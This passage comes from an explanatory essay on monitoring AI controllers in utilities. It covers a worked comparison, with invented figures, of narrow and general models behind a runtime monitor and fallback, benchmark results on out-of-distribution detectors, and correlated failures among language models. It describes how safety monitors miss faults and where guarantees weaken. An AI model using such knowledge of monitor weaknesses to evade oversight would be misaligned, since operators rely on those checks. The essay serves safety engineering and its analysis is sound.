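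This is good evidence that conventional software can hold a language model to fixed permissions. It is much weaker evidence for letting such a model help control a grid, because none of the nine tools could open a circuit breaker, and the actions that needed approval were simulations and forecasts. The test program also gave the approvals itself, so the study can't show whether a tired operator would reject a bad request.

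### A comparison with invented figures

The following example uses invented figures to compare a narrow and a general model in the same control job. The controller acts 10,000 times a year, and 10 of those actions are outside the operating envelope.

| | Narrow model | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error inside the envelope | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Chance of error outside the envelope | 0.2 | 0.05 |
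| Yearly errors inside (9,990 actions) | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Yearly errors outside (10 actions) | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Rare harm through unneeded capabilities | 0 | 0.1 |
| Total without a monitor | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Total if a monitor catches 90% of unfamiliar conditions | 0.3 | 1.15 |

Without a monitor, the general model does better because it handles unfamiliar conditions better. With a monitor and a perfectly safe fallback, most of those conditions no longer reach either model, and the narrow model's accuracy in ordinary conditions decides the result. If *c* is the share of unfamiliar conditions that the monitor catches, the totals are

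narrow = 0.1 + 2(1 − *c*)

general = 1.1 + 0.5(1 − *c*)

The two models make the same number of errors when 1.5(1 − *c*) = 1, so *c* = 1/3. The narrow model makes fewer if the monitor catches more than a third of unfamiliar conditions.

This counts every error equally, but errors in a storm are usually much more expensive. Suppose that an error outside the envelope costs *w* times as much as one inside, and that the rare harm through unneeded capabilities costs just as much. The costs are then equal when

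1 − *c* = 0.6/*w* + 0.067

For the narrow model to be better, the monitor has to catch 87% of unfamiliar conditions when *w* = 10 and 93% when *w* = 1,000, so a 90% monitor would not be enough at the higher value. If the rare harm is no worse than an ordinary error, the requirement at *w* = 1,000 rises to 99.9%. A low break-even point therefore depends on unfamiliar conditions being only slightly more dangerous than ordinary ones.

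False alarms don't add errors if the fallback is perfectly safe, but they cost money and take up operators' attention. If the monitor raises an alarm for 1% of ordinary actions, the station gets about 100 false alarms and nine real ones a year. The fallback may pump when power is expensive, and operators may start to ignore the alarms. False alarms also reduce the narrow model's advantage, because the fallback replaces it in the ordinary conditions where it does best. If 38% of ordinary actions trigger a false alarm, the break-even point for equally serious errors rises from 33% to 56%.

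If the fallback itself fails in a share *u* of the unfamiliar conditions it takes over, both totals rise by 10*cu* errors. The break-even point stays the same, but the monitor becomes less useful. With *c* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.05, the narrow model's total is 0.75 and the general model's is 1.6, which is also the general model's total without a monitor. If *u* is any higher, the general model does better without the monitor. The narrow model with the monitor still makes fewer errors than the general model without one until *u* reaches about one in seven.

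Whether a fallback is safe depends on the plant. An operator can usually stop a pump for an hour but can't simply stop a grid. *Assured autonomy* (2025) describes a series of fallbacks for power grids, starting with cautious changes to generator output, then automatic protection, and finally deliberately cutting off some customers. The last may prevent a wider blackout, but it harms the customers who lose power.

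### How well monitors detect unfamiliar conditions

A monitor that detects one kind of fault very well can be nearly useless for another. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a neural network that lands a simulated spacecraft, using nine kinds of fault. The table shows how many normal steps the most discriminating detector flagged by mistake when its threshold was set to flag 95% of the faulty steps. It also shows how long the fastest detector, often a different one, took to raise an alarm at its usual threshold. The longest possible delay was 334 steps.

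| Fault | Normal steps flagged | Shortest average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 0% | 0.1 steps |
| Changed response to commands | 17% | 27 steps |
| Gradual drift | 49% | 81 steps |
| Stuck actuator | 51% | 32 steps |
| Delayed readings | 85% | 73 steps |

Across all nine faults, the best single detector flagged 37.8% of normal steps. A delay of 32 steps would be acceptable for a hilltop tank if each step took a minute, but not for a pressure surge.

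Mittag and colleagues also found that a careless test can make a detector look much better than it is. One detector scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.54 when they compared faulty and normal flights at the same point in the flight, because it had mostly detected that the flight was nearly over. Similarly, a waterworks monitor that raises an alarm every evening would look effective if engineers tested it only with evening faults.

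The same team reported better results in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their new detector learns how the state normally changes after each action and flags unusual changes. Across six simulated tasks, at the threshold where it caught 95% of faulty steps, it also flagged 12.8% of normal ones. For the invented controller, that would still mean nearly 1,300 false alarms a year. The main comparison covered only four kinds of fault and left out delayed readings, because the researchers couldn't vary the severity of the delays consistently in every task.

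Some real robots have done better. *RoboMonitor* (2026) reports that a monitor caught 15 of 18 failures in a packing task on a real robot and 11 of 12 in a simulated sorting task, with no false handovers. Overall, it caught 87% of failures, close to the 90% in the comparison. But recognizing a failed packing step is probably easier than recognizing a condition that no engineer anticipated.

General models may be harder to monitor because their training is so broad that it is difficult to say what is unfamiliar to them. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), standard unfamiliarity detectors on a general robot model had a balanced accuracy of only 54% to 70%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs left alone, so guessing gives 50%. In *ReAP* (2026), a newer monitor that also predicts the consequences of the robot's actions reached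 71% to 90% on three real tasks. In the invented comparison, the break-even point would fall to 25% if a utility could monitor only the narrow model.

There is less evidence from plant data. In *TS-OOD*, Gungor, Rios and colleagues (2025) found that most leading detectors perform poorly on time series, the kind of data that plant sensors produce. *From Benchmarks to Production* (2026) tested detectors on data from electricity production. The detectors did well on the kind of plant they had learned from, but lost accuracy on hydroelectric and thermal plants. A combination of several detectors held up better than the best individual ones.

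Mathematical guarantees don't solve the problem either. The method in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) can guarantee a limit on false alarms, but its authors treat the monitor's accuracy as something to measure in experiments. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) does give a limit on missed alarms:

chance of a missed alarm ≤ *δ* + 1/(*n* + 1) + *d*

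Here *δ* is the engineers' target miss rate, *n* is the number of fault examples they used to set the threshold, and *d* measures how much the faults met in service differ from those examples, from 0 to 1. With *δ* = 0.05 and 19 examples, the limit is 10% if the faults in service are of the same kind as the examples (*d* = 0). If *d* is 0.3, the limit rises to 40%. A utility can't measure *d* for a fault it has never seen, so the guarantee is weakest for unfamiliar faults, where the utility needs it most.

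Simpler checks can fill some of the gaps. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring data flow and the model's response time, as well as how unfamiliar its inputs are. Delayed readings were among the hardest faults for the learned detectors to catch, but if each reading carries a reliable timestamp, a fixed rule can reject old ones immediately.

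These results suggest that a 90% catch rate is plausible for obvious faults but optimistic for subtle ones. A utility should measure the catch rate separately for each fault, along with false alarms and delay, before relying on a monitor to compensate for a narrow model's brittleness.

### When many sites fail together

The invented comparison covers a single site. Suppose instead that 40 pumping stations each have a 5% chance of failing in a severe storm. On average, two will fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more failing is about one in 50,000. If all 40 run the same controller and meet the same conditions, there may be a 5% chance that they all fail at once. Repair crews can deal with two failed stations in a night, but probably not with 40.

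Running more copies of the same software does not protect against design errors, as Sha and colleagues noted in 1995. *GURU* (2026) reports that in nuclear plants, the main concern about simultaneous failures is software faults shared by identical copies, and that the established defense is to use different designs.

Language models from different developers are less diverse than they appear. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of exam questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even after accounting for shared developers. Utilities that all buy the best available model may therefore have similar weaknesses, even if they buy from different companies.

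Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), errors by agents running the same model had a correlation of about 0.68. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

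10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4

Asking ten copies for a second opinion is thus worth little more than asking one.

Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, cautions that some of this agreement may arise because some questions are harder for every model. Suppose two unrelated models each get 10% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones wrong, and half the questions are hard. Each is wrong 30% of the time, so if their errors were independent across all questions, both would be wrong on 9% of them. Instead, both are wrong on 13%, because each makes more errors on the hard questions. This matters for explaining the correlation but less for a utility, because buying a different model won't help if every available one fails in a hard frost.

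The correlation is also far from complete. In the simulated nuclear control room, the four general models mostly failed in different attack sessions.

No one seems to have directly measured how often narrow controllers distilled from one teacher fail together. The closest evidence comes from two Llama models in the study by Kim and colleagues, one apparently built on the other's language model. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Students of one teacher are trained on the same mistakes and may inherit the same hidden traits, so their failures are probably not independent. Training each student further on its own site's data might make them differ more, but mainly in ordinary conditions, since few sites have records of serious failures.

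Diversity helps most when sites can support one another, for example when one station can supply a neighbor's customers. Diversity doesn't reduce the average number of failures and can increase it. If the 40 utilities chose different controllers with an average failure rate of 8% instead of 5%, they would expect 3.2 failures in the storm instead of two. They may be able to diversify without this increase. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier research showing that many equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases.

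Diversity within a site may be even more valuable. A monitor trained on the same records as the controller could miss the same unusual conditions, and a fallback that reads the same frozen sensor will fail along with the model it replaces. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that using different algorithms or types of sensor reduces such shared failures. At the pumping station, a pressure gauge at the bottom of the tank could reveal that the level sensor has frozen, and it might improve safety more than a second AI model would.
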